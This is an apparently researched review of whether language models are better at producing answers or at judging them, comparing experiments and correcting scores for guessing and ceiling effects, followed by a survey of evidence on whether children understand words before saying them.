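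The first-letter test is harder to pass that way. With 20 more attempts and no hint, models found 11% of the missing English words. They found 62% when given the right first letter and only 5% when given a wrong one. In Chinese, giving the first character raised the figure from 5% to 34%. The letter may have helped the models search for a word that fitted, rather than retrieve one they had almost recalled. Even so, they could hardly have found "unilateralism" without already linking the word to its meaning in some way.

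The result is less secure in Chinese. Xia and colleagues also made the wrong options harder to rule out and required the models to define the word when they saw it. Their strictest count treats any failed or ambiguous test as non-recognition. By that count, in English the models recognised 1.7 missing words for every one they did not recognise, but in Chinese only 0.65.

### Three kinds of gap

Davidson and colleagues call it a generation-verification gap when a model's ability to judge outputs is ahead of its ability to produce them. They distinguish three kinds of gap, involving facts, computations and matters of taste. These also differ in how easily researchers can score the two abilities and trace where a model acquired them.

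For a factual gap, researchers can score both abilities objectively and, with invented facts, trace both to particular training sentences.

Factorising is an example of a computational gap, since checking that 59 × 61 is 3,599 is easier than finding those two factors. The answers are objectively right or wrong, but a model's skill at such problems is hard to trace because it probably comes from many scattered examples.

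A model shows an aesthetic gap when it prefers a stronger model's writing to its own but cannot match it. There is no agreed correct answer about which writing is better, and it is even harder to trace where the ability to judge it comes from.

This division is also why the researchers see no conflict between their results and *The Generative AI Paradox*, although they call it an open question why the two gaps run in opposite directions.

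However, none of the three kinds describes the paradox well, because they leave out understanding a text that is in front of the model, where the evidence for a reversed order is strongest. To choose a summary of an article, a model doesn't need to recall a fact from training, and it rarely needs to calculate. Nor is the choice a matter of taste, since a summary that says Anna sued Ben is wrong if Ben sued Anna. Success with Hoibalbali doesn't show that a model will understand a story about three friends building a house.

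### The same model as speaker and listener

Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, came closer to that kind of task. They tested 14 models on the same items in two roles. The speaker had to give an appropriate response, and the listener had to judge a response. Their "listening" is the same as "judging" in this report.

One task used questions with a false assumption, such as "How old is the current king of France?" A good speaker points out that there is no such king. The listener reads a question and an answer, then classifies the answer as accepting the assumption, rejecting it or unclear. The actual questions were in German and were about politics. Because the researchers took the speakers' answers from earlier studies, they could include only three models.

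The second task, also in German, turned on small words, as in the difference between "the sun" and "a sun". The speaker filled a gap with one of two words, and the listener said whether a completed sentence was appropriate. The third was deduction, in English. The speaker supplied a colour that made a conclusion follow from some statements, and the listener said whether a given conclusion followed. These are the scores of seven of the models on the second and third tasks:

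| Model | Small words: speaking | Small words: judging | Deduction: speaking | Deduction: judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 60% | 96% | 48% | 56% |
| LLaMA-8B | 45% | 32% | 3% | 51% |
| Qwen-3-14B | 42% | 98% | 0% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 92% | 50% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97% | 99% | 69% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 82% | 32% | 5% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 86% | 100% | 100% |

On small words, 10 of the 14 models did better as judges than as speakers, and the other four did better as speakers. On deduction, six did better as judges, six did better as speakers, and two did equally well in both roles. On false assumptions, the two small models did much better as judges on both sets of questions. GPT-4o did much better as a judge on one set (63% to 38%) but slightly better as a speaker on the other (84% to 78%).

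The small-word task is the fairest of the three because both roles offer two choices, so a guess is equally likely to be right in either. But the model sees both candidates when "speaking", so this is not quite production. Most models still did better at judging than at speaking. When speaking, many often chose "a" where the context required "the", although they correctly judged the finished sentence to be wrong.

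GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two of the strongest models tested, showed a small reversal of this pattern. They chose the right word every time but misjudged 14% and 18% of the sentences, respectively. They may have been too tolerant, because a sentence with the less suitable article can still pass as "appropriate". No people did the judging task for comparison. GPT-4.1 is a larger exception, because it did better at speaking than at judging on deduction, but its judging there was below the 50% expected by chance.

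Some of the other scores reflect how well the models followed instructions more than they reflect either ability. The researchers asked for one-word answers, used a program to read them and, judging by the scores, counted unreadable answers as wrong. On deduction, the program could read only 5% of Claude's judgments, and Claude scored 5%, so nearly all the readable ones must have been right. The program could read none of Qwen-3-14B's deduction answers as a speaker, and none of Qwen-3-8B's in either role. On small words, Olmo-2-13B appeared to judge 71 points better than it spoke, the largest gap of all, but only 38% of its spoken answers were readable.

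### Does a correct judgment predict a correct answer?

A model could score well in both roles and still succeed on different items in each. Sieker and Zarrieß therefore calculated a difference for each model and task:

Δ = P(speaks correctly | judges correctly) − P(speaks correctly | judges wrongly)

Here P is a probability and the upright bar means "given that". If speaking depends on the ability to judge, the model should speak better on the items that it judges correctly, and Δ should be positive. The results for GPT-4o, whose answers were almost all readable, were as follows:

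| Task | Spoke correctly when it judged correctly | Spoke correctly when it judged wrongly | Δ, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| False assumptions, first set | 97% | 3% | +94 |
| False assumptions, second set | 61% | 5% | +56 |
| Small words | 64% | 100% | −36 |
| Deduction | 92% | 14% | +78 |

On the small-word task, GPT-4o chose correctly for every item it misjudged, but for only 64% of those it judged correctly. The researchers could calculate Δ only where a model had judged some items correctly and others wrongly. Of the 30 such cases across all the models and tasks, Δ was negative in 16, positive in 11 and zero in three. Ten of the 16 negative results came from the small-word task.

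The researchers conclude that judging an item correctly does not reliably predict speaking correctly about it. This counts against the idea that models must be able to judge something before they can produce it. It doesn't mean that good judgment gets in the way of speaking, because a habit of saying "a" could make Δ negative on its own. A model with that habit will speak well on items that need "a", and some models judged those items less well than items that need "the".

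The large positive values also need careful interpretation. The paper says that listeners judged "a model-generated response" to each false assumption, but not which model generated it. If GPT-4o was judging its own answers, labelling almost everything as a rejection would make it right whenever it had rejected the assumption and wrong otherwise. That would produce a Δ close to +94 without any skill at judging.

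### Mathematics does not follow the same order

The order that Davidson and colleagues found for facts doesn't hold for every task. *Mind the Gap* (2024) measured how much models gained from checking their own answers. Small models such as Qwen-2 0.5B could produce some correct answers but gained nothing from checking their answers. With some methods of checking, the gain relative to a model's own ability grew with pretraining compute. This suggests that models can start producing some correct answers before they can judge answers usefully, although the study compared different models rather than following one as it learned.

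*Mind the Gap* also found no gap on a set of factual questions, which seems to contradict the results for invented facts. Davidson and colleagues reply that those facts had probably appeared often enough in the model's training data for production to catch up.

In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), researchers at the company Essential AI tested 40 versions of OLMo-2 models saved at different points in pretraining. They gave each version reasoning with planted mistakes, followed by the word "Wait," to prompt a second look. In 231 of 240 pairings of a version with a problem set, the model recovered from at least one mistake, and recoveries became more common with training. Some ability to deal with errors therefore appears well before developers train a model to reason. But a single recovery is weak evidence of that ability, and the researchers did not test whether models could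 spot mistakes before they could solve the problems.

The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) says that even advanced reasoning models often struggle to judge whether their own solutions are right. It also calls judging solutions easier than producing them, because judging usually earns higher rewards in training. These claims can both be true because a model that guesses "correct" or "incorrect" will earn a reward about half the time if the two are equally common.

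*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether one ability helps the other. The researchers trained two copies of each of three small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics. They rewarded one copy for solving problems and the other only for judging whether its own solutions were right. They then had all the copies judge solutions by a different model.

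Training on solving problems left the smallest model's judging score at 46%, lowered the middle model's from 60% to 55% and raised the largest model's from 64% to 69%. Training on judging raised all three scores, to 62%, 66% and 70% respectively. The models trained only on judging also solved about as many problems, on average, as those trained on solving, and the largest did so with about a quarter as much text.

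Chen and colleagues take this to mean that learning to judge improves production, while learning to produce does not improve judging. The second claim is doubtful for their largest model, whose judging improved almost as much from practice at solving as from practice at judging. The first claim is closer to what happens in humans, where understanding supports production. But a model can check a solution by solving the problem again and comparing the answers, so the models that practised judging may have had plenty of practice at solving too.

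## The case that the gap comes from the test

Whether a model seems better at producing or at judging depends heavily on the test. GPT-4 stopped choosing the right news summaries once the errors in the wrong ones became subtle, and GPT 5.4 did better at judging facts than at producing them almost entirely because the judging test was easier to guess on. Some researchers therefore suspect that the choice of test can make either ability look stronger, whatever the model understands.

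### The price of a coat

A child who fails a test may lack the ability being tested, or may have lost track of a long instruction. Psychologists have often disagreed about which explains a particular mistake, including some mistakes in grammar. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank (one of the psychologists behind Wordbank) apply this argument to language models.

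Task demands are different from the difficulty of the skill being tested. In an arithmetic test, larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder. Presenting the sum as a story about shopping adds a task demand, because a child who can add may still fail to follow the story.

Hu and Frank tested four abilities, each with a more demanding and a less demanding method:

| Ability | More demanding method | Less demanding method |
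|---|---|---|
| Completing a grid of digits | The model writes the missing digits | Researchers compare the probabilities of several possible answers |
| Resisting a tempting wrong answer | The model writes the answer | Researchers compare the probabilities of the right answer and the tempting one |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Researchers ask which word comes next and measure the right word's probability | Researchers measure the right word's probability straight after the passage |
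| Telling good grammar from bad | Researchers ask which of two sentences is more correct | Researchers compare the two sentences' probabilities |

One grid has the rows 593, 892, 197 and 847, 143, 542, followed by 122, 527 and a blank. The middle digit stays the same within a row, and every row uses the first digits 5, 8 and 1 and the last digits 3, 2 and 7, so the answer is 823. In one of the puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, though many people would say $3.

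The researchers tested 13 open base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The less demanding method generally gave higher scores, and the difference, which they call the demand gap, tended to be largest in the smallest models. They also tested OLMo 7B on the digit grids and word prediction at ten points in its training. Both abilities appeared earlier with the less demanding method. Two researchers could therefore disagree about when a model acquired an ability only because one had it write answers and the other compared probabilities.

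In the Pythia family, however, the gap between writing and choosing hardly changed with model size. Across all the models, the link between size and the gap was not statistically significant for the price puzzles.

Guessing may also explain part of the result. A model that understands nothing about the price puzzles will still rate the right answer above the tempting one about half the time, but it will almost never write "$1.50", so it will have a large gap without any hidden ability. This seems to have happened with some of the small models, which rated the right answer slightly above the tempting one but rated other answers far above both. The grammar test is better evidence because both methods offer two choices. The gap shrank with model size there too, although it changed little in two of the model families, and the overall result was barely statistically significant.

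In a footnote, Hu and Frank suggest that *The Generative AI Paradox* may have found the opposite order because its wrong options were so hard to rule out. This fits GPT-4's fall from 100% to 19% on the news summaries, but it can't be the whole explanation. That paper used its own wrong options for only two of the 13 datasets, and people chose well from the same options as the models.

The theory also risks explaining too much, because a lag in production can be blamed on the demands of writing and a lag in judging on the options. It can't rule anything out without a way to measure task demands separately from the scores they are supposed to explain. Hu and Frank acknowledge that their notion of a task demand is informal. Their prediction about model size is more useful because it could have turned out false.

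### Why a model recognises the word it writes

Researchers may also build the comprehension-first order into the test when they test a model by comparing probabilities. Suppose that after "The keys to the cabinet", a model gives "were" a probability of 50%, "are" 30% and "is" 5%, and that it always writes its most probable word. It writes "were", so it fails a test that requires it to write "are", but it passes a test that only compares "are" with "is".

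Now suppose the model gives "are" a probability of 50% and every other word less. It writes "are", and it also passes the recognition test, because "are" is more probable than "is". In tests like these, a model always recognises the word it writes, though it can also recognise words it doesn't write.

Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, ran into this problem while comparing language models with people who have brain injuries. Some injuries destroy a person's ability to read but not to write, and others do the reverse. Saldaña Ulloa wanted to see whether small models such as GPT-2 could also have one ability without the other. But it was mathematically impossible for a model to write the right word and fail to recognise it, so the absence of such cases could not count as a finding. The two scores also both depended on the probability of the right word, so they rose and fell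 together. Saldaña Ulloa withdrew the statistic that had seemed to link the two abilities.

This weakens some of the evidence that models recognise before they produce, including part of the gap between writing and choosing in Hu and Frank's experiments. It doesn't affect the evidence for the reversed order, because the proof covers only models that always write their most probable word, and only tests that compare probabilities directly. GPT-4 picked its words partly at random and answered questions about the options, so it could write a good answer and then choose a bad one.

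The proof doesn't cover the invented facts about Hoibalbali either, because Davidson and colleagues asked their models whether each answer was correct, but something similar may still have happened. To accept "Hoibalbali", a model may only need to rate it more likely than not, but to write the name it has to rank it above every other name. Recall would then be a higher threshold than recognition on the same scale. This would explain the order, which would still be real. The same may be true of a person who recognises an actor's name but couldn't recall it.

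### What a model answers when asked

Researchers can avoid the built-in order by asking the model a question, but Hu and Levy found that the answer may not match the model's probabilities. In one of their tasks, the model had to prefer "The archer released the arrow" to "The archer released the interview". They either measured the probabilities of the two final words directly or first asked the model which word was more likely to come next.

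Each question had three wordings. Answers tended to correlate more weakly with the direct measurements when the task and its wording were less like ordinary next-word prediction. Models that performed above chance also did better when they saw a good and a bad sentence together than when they judged each alone. So even two similar questions, such as "Is this a good English sentence?" and "Which of these is the better English sentence?", can lead to different conclusions about what a model knows.

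Hu and Levy suggest borrowing a distinction from linguistics between competence, what a speaker knows about a language, and performance, what the speaker does with it on a particular occasion. A tired person may say "The keys to the cabinet is missing" while knowing that the verb should be "are". A model's probabilities would correspond to competence and its answers to performance.

They also discuss an objection by the linguist Roni Katzir. People can often correct a mistake if they have more time, but extra time doesn't help a model, because its training and input fix its probabilities. Katzir therefore argues that a model's failures reflect flaws in its competence. This is less convincing for models that write out their reasoning, since each step adds to the input and can change the answer. Hu and Levy make a similar point about reasoning and about giving the model examples. They gave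 no examples in their own experiments, so their results may understate how well a model can report its knowledge when it is properly instructed.

### John infuriated Bill

Human production and comprehension also differ in ways unrelated to which is better. Someone who reads "John infuriated Bill" and continues the story will usually mention John next, because he seems to be the cause. After "John praised Bill", people are more likely to mention Bill, who presumably did something to deserve it.

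If the story already continues with "He", people become more likely to choose John in both cases, because English speakers tend to use a pronoun for the subject of the previous sentence. A writer who meant Bill would have been more likely to repeat his name, and readers take this into account.

Lam, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility*, looked for the same shift in four models, using 271 verbs and four kinds of prompt. One prompt had the model continue the story, another had it choose between the two people, and a third asked a yes-or-no question about whether the subject came next. The fourth used the same question but measured the probability of "Yes". The researchers could not use the probability of "he", because the word is the same whether it means John or Bill.

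The human shift appeared in six of the 16 combinations of model and prompt. Both Llama models showed it with the two yes-or-no prompts, and GPT-4o showed it when answering yes or no and when continuing the story. Qwen never did. The larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, came closest to people when it answered yes or no:

| Difference, in percentage points | People | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
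| Extra choices of John after "he", with verbs like "infuriated" | 16.8 | 20.8 |
| Extra choices of John after "he", with verbs like "praised" | 35.2 | 31.0 |
| Effect of the verb when continuing the story | 47.2 | 19.4 |
| Effect of the verb when interpreting "he" | 28.8 | 9.2 |

The word "he" changed the model's choice about as much as it changed people's, but the verb had much less effect on the model than on people. Lam and colleagues warn against generalising from the match, since it occurred in only one of the six cases.

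The prompt that had models continue the story, as people had, worked least well overall. A researcher who used only that task would therefore have concluded that models were less humanlike than a yes-or-no question suggests. But answering whether John will come next is not really production. The experiment shows that some models can give different answers for the two roles, as people do, and that a change of wording can make the difference disappear.

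### Rating a poem about a hedgehog

In *Production and Perception in LLMs*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B without asking it for an answer. They had it write poems on 1,089 topics, each an animal or a pair of animals, and recorded the probability of each token as the model wrote it.

Then they put the same poem after two different prompts and measured the probabilities again for each. One prompt was another request to write, such as "I would like you to write a poem about a hedgehog". The other presented the poem as finished and asked the model to rate it, though the model never gave a rating. If only the text of the poem mattered, both prompts should have changed the probabilities by about the same amount.

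The second request to write changed each token's probability by 0.010 on average, or one percentage point, while the request for a rating changed it by 0.034. The researchers then tried four ways of asking for a poem and three of asking for an opinion. Switching from writing to rating changed the probabilities by 0.028 to 0.040, depending on the wording. Switching between two requests to write changed them by 0.010 to 0.024.

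The same pattern appeared in four more open models. On average, the change between writing and rating was 1.53 times as large as the change between two writing prompts in Mistral-7B, 1.72 times in Gemma-2-9B, 1.80 in Llama-3.1-8B, 2.09 in EuroLLM-9B and 2.11 in Qwen2.5-7B. The first pair of writing prompts in Llama had given a ratio of about 3.5, but those prompts were almost identical, which made the contrast with rating look larger than it did with more varied wording.

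The effect was strongest at the start of a poem and faded as the model had more of the poem as context. The probabilities also remained highly correlated between roles, at about 0.97 to 0.98 in Llama. Marklová and colleagues say it is unclear how meaningful such a difference is.

The gap may just reflect different expectations about the text. A poem that a user asks the model to rate could be by anyone, including a child or a famous poet, while a poem that the model has to write will probably resemble its usual style. The researchers also didn't compare the rating prompts with each other, so two ways of asking for an opinion might differ as much as writing and rating do. The experiment measures a difference between roles, but it can't show that a model is better at either, because it has no right or wrong answers.

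### Correcting for luck

When questions have right answers, scores from different kinds of test need to be corrected for guessing before they are compared. Suppose a model gets 60% of open questions right, and 75% when it chooses between two options. Without this correction, it seems 15 points better at recognising answers than at producing them.

But suppose that it really knows the answers to only 50 out of 100 two-option questions. It gets those 50 right, guesses on the other 50 and gets about 25 of them right too, for a total of 75. The usual correction works backwards from the total:

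corrected score = (score − chance) ÷ (100% − chance)

With two options, correcting the 75% recognition score for guessing gives (75 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50), or 50%. If lucky guesses are negligible on the open questions, recognition goes from 15 points ahead to 10 points behind. With four options, the same 75% would be corrected to 67%, and recognition would still be ahead.

The correction changes several earlier results. These include the facts about share prices, basketball and lotteries, as well as the experiment in which Midjourney drew pictures and other systems chose between two of them:

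| Test | Producing | Judging or choosing | Judging or choosing, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | 46% |
| Facts, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 66% |
| Facts, GPT 5.4 Nano | 0% | 39% | −22% |
| Pictures, COCO | 85% | 88% | 76% |
| Pictures, PaintSkill | 80% | 85% | 70% |
| Pictures, T2ICompBench | 71% | 88% | 76% |
| Pictures, DrawBench | 63% | 85% | 70% |

The two large models are about equally good at stating and judging facts. GPT 5.4 Nano has the largest uncorrected gap of the six GPT and Gemini models that Davidson and colleagues tested, but it judged facts less accurately than chance. Choosing was ahead of production on all four picture sets before the correction, but production was ahead on two of them afterwards. So the correction can strengthen or weaken the case for a reversed order.

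Davidson and colleagues propose a different correction. It subtracts the score that a model could get by always giving the more common verdict:

U′ = U − max(α, 1 − α)

If only one candidate answer in ten is wrong, a model can get a judging score of 90% by accepting everything, so the correction counts a score of 92% as only 2 points. This is a sensible way to measure whether a judge is useful, but the result isn't on the same scale as a production score. When half the candidates are wrong, a perfect judge gets 50 points while a perfect producer gets 100, so a model that did both perfectly would seem to be better at producing. The gaps reported for the GPT and Gemini models don't include this correction.

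The usual formula is also flawed, because it assumes blind guessing. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 83% on TruthfulQA v2, which has two options per question, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten, so that a blind guess would be right 10% of the time. The wrong options evidently had something in common that distinguished them from the right ones. Models don't necessarily use such clues when they can see the question, so 83% isn't the right figure to subtract for every model on TruthfulQA v2, but the 50% expected from blind guessing may be too low.

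Options can also help a model catch its mistakes. Chandak and colleagues found that models often solve a multiple-choice problem as if it had no options, then try again if their answer isn't on the list. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, scores fell by more than 20% when the researchers removed the options. Guessing probably explains only part of the drop. If a model fell from 80% with four options to 60% without them, its score with options, corrected for guessing, would still be 73%.

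Luck cannot explain every lead for judging, either. The early lead in the models that learned about Hoibalbali survives any correction for guessing.

### When there is no room to improve

A model that produces every answer correctly can only do equally well or worse at judging, so any mistake it makes as a judge will look like a reversal. This is one reason for caution about the results for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which chose the right small word every time in the experiment by Sieker and Zarrieß but misjudged some of the finished sentences.

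Suppose a model writes correct answers to 99 out of 100 easy questions and judges 95 correctly. On harder questions, it might write 40 correct answers and judge 60 correctly, even after correction for guessing. The same model would appear to reverse the comprehension-first order on the easy test and follow it on the hard one. Davidson and colleagues saw something similar during training, when a clear lead for judging disappeared as both scores approached their maximum.

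The same problem occurs at the bottom of the scale. If a model can't produce any correct answers, its corrected judging score can fall below its production score only if it judges worse than chance, as GPT 5.4 Nano did. Researchers who want to know whether a model is better at producing or judging answers therefore need questions of medium difficulty, or several sets ranging from easy to hard.

If a model writes perfect sentences but rejects one good sentence in ten, those rejections are still mistakes. The ceiling on production scores only makes it hard to say whether the model is generally better at writing than at judging.

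### The reply from someone who needs a verdict

A teacher who uses a model to mark essays may not care why it makes mistakes. The teacher relies on the mark and usually sees nothing else, so if a good essay gets a low mark, it hardly helps that the model's probabilities partly reflected the essay's quality. For this purpose, following the marking instructions and keeping track of a long essay are part of the task.

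This is a strong reply to anyone who blames a model's bad verdicts on the test, but it works only if the test resembles the job. A model that fails when a researcher demands a one-word answer may mark essays well when it can explain its reasoning. The cause of a mistake also matters for fixing it. Clearer instructions may be enough if the model misunderstood the original ones, but they won't help if it cannot tell a good argument from a bad one.

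The reply also doesn't settle whether models reverse the human order. That claim is about how comprehension relates to production, and a verdict made unreliable by a confusing question is poor evidence about either ability.

### What a fair comparison would need

An experiment on understanding news articles could have people and models both write summaries and judge other summaries of the same articles. Sieker and Zarrieß used the same items for both roles, but doing this with people takes care because writing a summary prepares them to judge one. Half of the people could write about the first set of articles and judge summaries of the second, while the other half did the reverse. A model could do both tasks on the same articles in separate conversations.

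The wrong summaries should contain mistakes that people and models make. They should come from several writers, so that a judge can't pick out the right answer by its style or favour its own work. The researchers would correct the scores for guessing and choose articles that were neither too easy nor too hard. They would also need a rule for refusals, since a model that declines to write a summary scores zero, while one that guesses when judging summaries is often right.

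Both tasks should be equally familiar. A chatbot may have had far more practice at writing summaries than at replying with a single letter, and people who have sat many school exams may find multiple choice easier than others do. Giving a few worked examples before each task would help, as would trying several wordings of the instructions, given how much the wording affected Lam and colleagues' models.

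Most importantly, the same people should do both tasks. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, people chose answers but didn't write any for the comparison, and Sieker and Zarrieß had no people judge. Lam and colleagues could draw on an earlier study in which people both continued sentences and interpreted them, but the question of whether "he" meant John or Bill had no correct answer. So none of these studies can show whether a person and a model that write equally well would also judge equally well.

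## How far children understand words before they say them

The claim that language models reverse the human order assumes that children understand words before they say them. The best evidence for this comes from children's first words, which psychologists have studied by watching infants' eyes, questioning parents and asking older children to name pictures.

### Italian infants at fifteen months

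In *Moderating Effects of Early Pointing on Developmental Trajectories of Word Comprehension*, mothers of Italian fifteen-month-olds filled in a checklist of 408 words. On average, the infants understood about 208 of the words and said about 24. At two years, they said 48% of the words on a second checklist, close to the 51% of the first that they had understood nine months earlier. This comparison is rough because the lists differed in length and only 53 of the 77 infants had results at two years. The gap at fifteen months is more reliable because both figures come from the same list and the same mothers.

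*Early acquisition of complex syntax in Mandarin-speaking infants* also reports checklist results for twelve Mandarin-learning infants aged 13 to 16 months, who on average understood 42 words and said nine. The Italian infants were about the same age but apparently understood five times as many words. The two checklists differ, and parents may also differ in what they count as understanding, so such figures are better evidence of which ability is ahead than of how far ahead it is.

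### Common words and rare ones

Looking tests find signs of understanding much earlier. Bergelson and Swingley tested six- to nine-month-olds, who looked more at a picture when a parent named it. The effect was almost as large among the six- and seven-month-olds alone, at about six percentage points. According to their parents, none of the infants said any of the tested words, so even a little understanding would put comprehension ahead of production.

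Bergelson and Swingley also tested older children. The effect was still about six points at 10 to 13 months, then rose to 29 points at 14 to 16 months, although that group had only seven children. The researchers suggest that around fourteen months, children become better at following whole sentences or realise that the test is a searching game. If so, part of the jump comes from coping better with the test rather than from knowing more words.

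The same researchers repeated the experiment with new words and with video clips instead of photographs. *Early word comprehension in infants* (2015) reports that 49 infants aged 6 to 16 months again looked at the named clip more than chance would predict.

Other laboratories have had less success. Kartushina and Mayor's preregistered study, *Word knowledge in six- to nine-month-old Norwegian infants?* (2019), tested 50 infants in Oslo. The infants did not look at a picture more when they heard its name than when they heard the name of the other picture.

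Kartushina and Mayor proposed another explanation for the American result. English-speaking parents say "hand" about six times as often as "yogurt". An infant who knows neither word may still have noticed that one is common and the other rare, and may match the common word to the thing she sees more often. Across the eight word pairs in the American study, the effect tended to be larger when the two words differed more in frequency.

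To test whether infants relied only on word frequency, the researchers showed them a car and a couch and played a sentence with the word "water". Norwegian infants hear both "water" and "car" often, so infants who relied only on frequency should have looked at the car, but they showed no preference for it.

The researchers then added 20 more infants and split the group by age, which they had not planned to do. The eight- and nine-month-olds did look more at the named picture, by 11 points, but the effect was clear only when one word was much more common than the other. Kartushina and Mayor conclude that infants of this age link words to things only weakly, and partly need a difference in word frequency to tell which picture is named. Infants may also be more likely to know at least one of the two words when a pair includes a very common word, such as "car".

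In *No Evidence of Robust Noun-Referent Associations*, Steil, Friedrich and Schild (2021) tested 42 infants in Germany, aged up to 14 months, and also found no overall preference for the named picture. These infants, too, did better when the words differed in frequency.

The voice may have made a difference. The American infants in the first study heard their own parents, whereas the Norwegian infants heard a recording of an unfamiliar woman and the German infants heard an unfamiliar man. In *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words* (Foushee and Srinivasan, 2024), caregivers named the pictures in a Tseltal Maya community in southern Mexico, where adults carry infants on their backs and seldom speak to them directly. Even so, 17 of the 21 infants looked more at the named picture. The infants were about eleven months old on average, and the effect was only four points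 among those under ten months. They also knew some greetings that adults use only with one another, so they must have learned them by overhearing.

Most of this dispute is about when understanding begins. If the Norwegian researchers are right, it may begin at eight or nine months rather than six, which is still before most children say their first word. The German result is a bigger problem for the claim that understanding comes before speech, because some of the infants were old enough to have started speaking. Even so, it doesn't show that they understood nothing, since infants can know a word and still look at the wrong picture.

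### Knowing that a banana is food

A child can look at the right picture without knowing exactly what a word means. Kartushina and Mayor describe earlier experiments in which six-month-olds failed to identify the named picture when both pictures were of similar things, such as a book and a ball. In another experiment, twelve-month-olds looked at a cookie as much when they heard "banana" as when they heard "cookie". Eighteen-month-olds looked at it more when they heard "cookie". So a six-month-old who hears "banana" and looks at a banana rather than hair may know only that the word has to do with food.

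Bergelson and Swingley partly answer this. In a second test, the infants saw a single scene, such as a face or a table with four food-related things on it, and 22 of the 33 looked more at the named part after hearing its name. A vague association with food would not help an infant find the banana among other foods. However, the average gain was only four points and wasn't statistically reliable across words.

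Researchers also use a loose standard for a child's first spoken words. A toddler who says "nana" for banana, or calls every animal a dog, still gets credit for the word. Adults know much more about a word than tests of comprehension or production require of children.

### What parents can tell

Parents, like researchers, have to infer what a child understands. If a father waves as he says "Wave bye-bye", his daughter may wave back without understanding the words.

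Attempts to check parents' reports have had mixed results. In the Norwegian study, the eight- and nine-month-olds did no better overall on words their parents had marked as understood than on other words. *Production Is Only Half the Story* (Alcock, 2017) describes how researchers checked a Kenyan checklist by visiting 17 children at home and testing them on particular words. The results were related to the parents' reports, but only by a lenient statistical standard.

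Still, parents would have to be very wrong to account for the whole gap. If the Italian mothers were wrong about three out of every four words they marked as understood, their infants would still have understood about 52 words and said 24.

Many versions of the checklists also count every word a child says as one she understands, so a child who said "dog" with no idea what it meant would not appear as an exception. Similarly, some probability tests are set up so that a model can never be scored as writing a word it fails to recognise. The checklists are therefore poor evidence that children understand every word they say, though they can show that children understand many words they don't say.

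Checklists are more useful for comparing words and languages. *Consistency in Early Vocabulary*, a chapter of a book based on the Wordbank data, covers 335 words in 15 languages. For each word, it estimates the age at which half of children understand it and the age at which half say it. The two ages correlated at 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect match, so words children understand early tend to be words they say early.

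The first words children say partly differ from the first words they understand. Alcock studied 208 Kenyan infants aged 8 to 20 months who were learning Kiswahili or Kigiriama, two closely related languages. Of the 50 words that the most infants understood, 12 were verbs in Kiswahili and 13 in Kigiriama. Of the 50 words that the most infants said, only about one was a verb in each language.

Alcock suggests that this may be due to how people use words with children. Earlier research found that parents tend to use verbs to get a child to do something, and nouns to get her to say something. A child who hears "Come here" can show that she understands by coming, and has no need to say "come". So a word can be missing from a child's speech because she has little use for it, even if she could say it.

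### Pointing at a squirrel and naming one

Researchers can test older children directly and rely less on parents. In *Noun and verb knowledge in monolingual preschool children across 17 languages*, Haman, Łuniewska and colleagues (2017) tested 639 children aged three to six. To test comprehension, they asked questions such as "Where is the squirrel?" and had the child choose from four pictures. To test production, they showed one picture and asked "What is this?" or "What is he doing?" The two tests used different words, matched for difficulty.

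These are the median scores across the languages, with the scores for pointing also corrected for guessing:

| Type of word | Pointing to the right picture | Pointing, corrected for guessing | Naming the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 98% | 97% | 82% |
| Verbs | 92% | 89% | 66% |

Guessing therefore explains very little of the gap. Comprehension was ahead of production in all 16 languages that the researchers compared. They left out isiXhosa because the ten children who spoke it scored much lower than the other children and an error had spoiled their test of verb comprehension.

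But the test favoured pointing in other ways. The researchers did not try to make the wrong pictures similar in meaning to the right one, so a child with only a rough idea of what a squirrel is could often rule them out. In the naming test, they accepted only the intended word, so a child got no credit for a reasonable synonym. Haman and colleagues acknowledge that the gap partly reflects the difference between choosing from four pictures and searching a whole vocabulary.

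Comprehension also seems to come before production in children between the ages covered by the Italian checklists and these picture tests. *Editorial to the South African Journal of Communication Disorders special issue* describes a study by Kunene-Nicolas and Ahmed, who found this order in 36 isiZulu-speaking children aged 25 to 36 months.

The largest study, Bornstein and Hendricks (2012), collected parents' reports on more than 100,000 children aged two to nine in sixteen developing countries. It tells us less than its size suggests because, according to Haman and colleagues, the parents answered only two yes-or-no questions: whether the child could understand what people said to them, and whether the child could speak at all. Among children aged two to five, the share reported to speak ranged from 84% in Sierra Leone to 99% in Uzbekistan.

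Haman and colleagues cite this survey as further evidence that comprehension comes first. However, a child who says ten words and a child who says a thousand could both get a "yes" for speaking. The survey can help identify children who are far behind, but it can't show how many words a typical child understands without saying them.

### How much of the lag comes from the mouth

A child who understands "banana" but doesn't say it may be unable to make the sounds or to recall the word. If the lag came only from difficulty making sounds, we would learn little from it about how understanding and production are related in the mind.

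Early speech probably depends a good deal on control of the mouth. *Moderating Effects of Early Pointing on Developmental Trajectories of Word Comprehension* describes a study by McGillion and colleagues, who found that babbling predicted when infants would say their first words and how many they would say at eighteen months. The age at which infants started pointing predicted how many words they understood at eighteen months, but neither measure of speech. This suggests that early speech depends partly on practice with sounds. Stromswold and Lichtenstein describe two more extreme cases, children who understood language but had essentially no speech.

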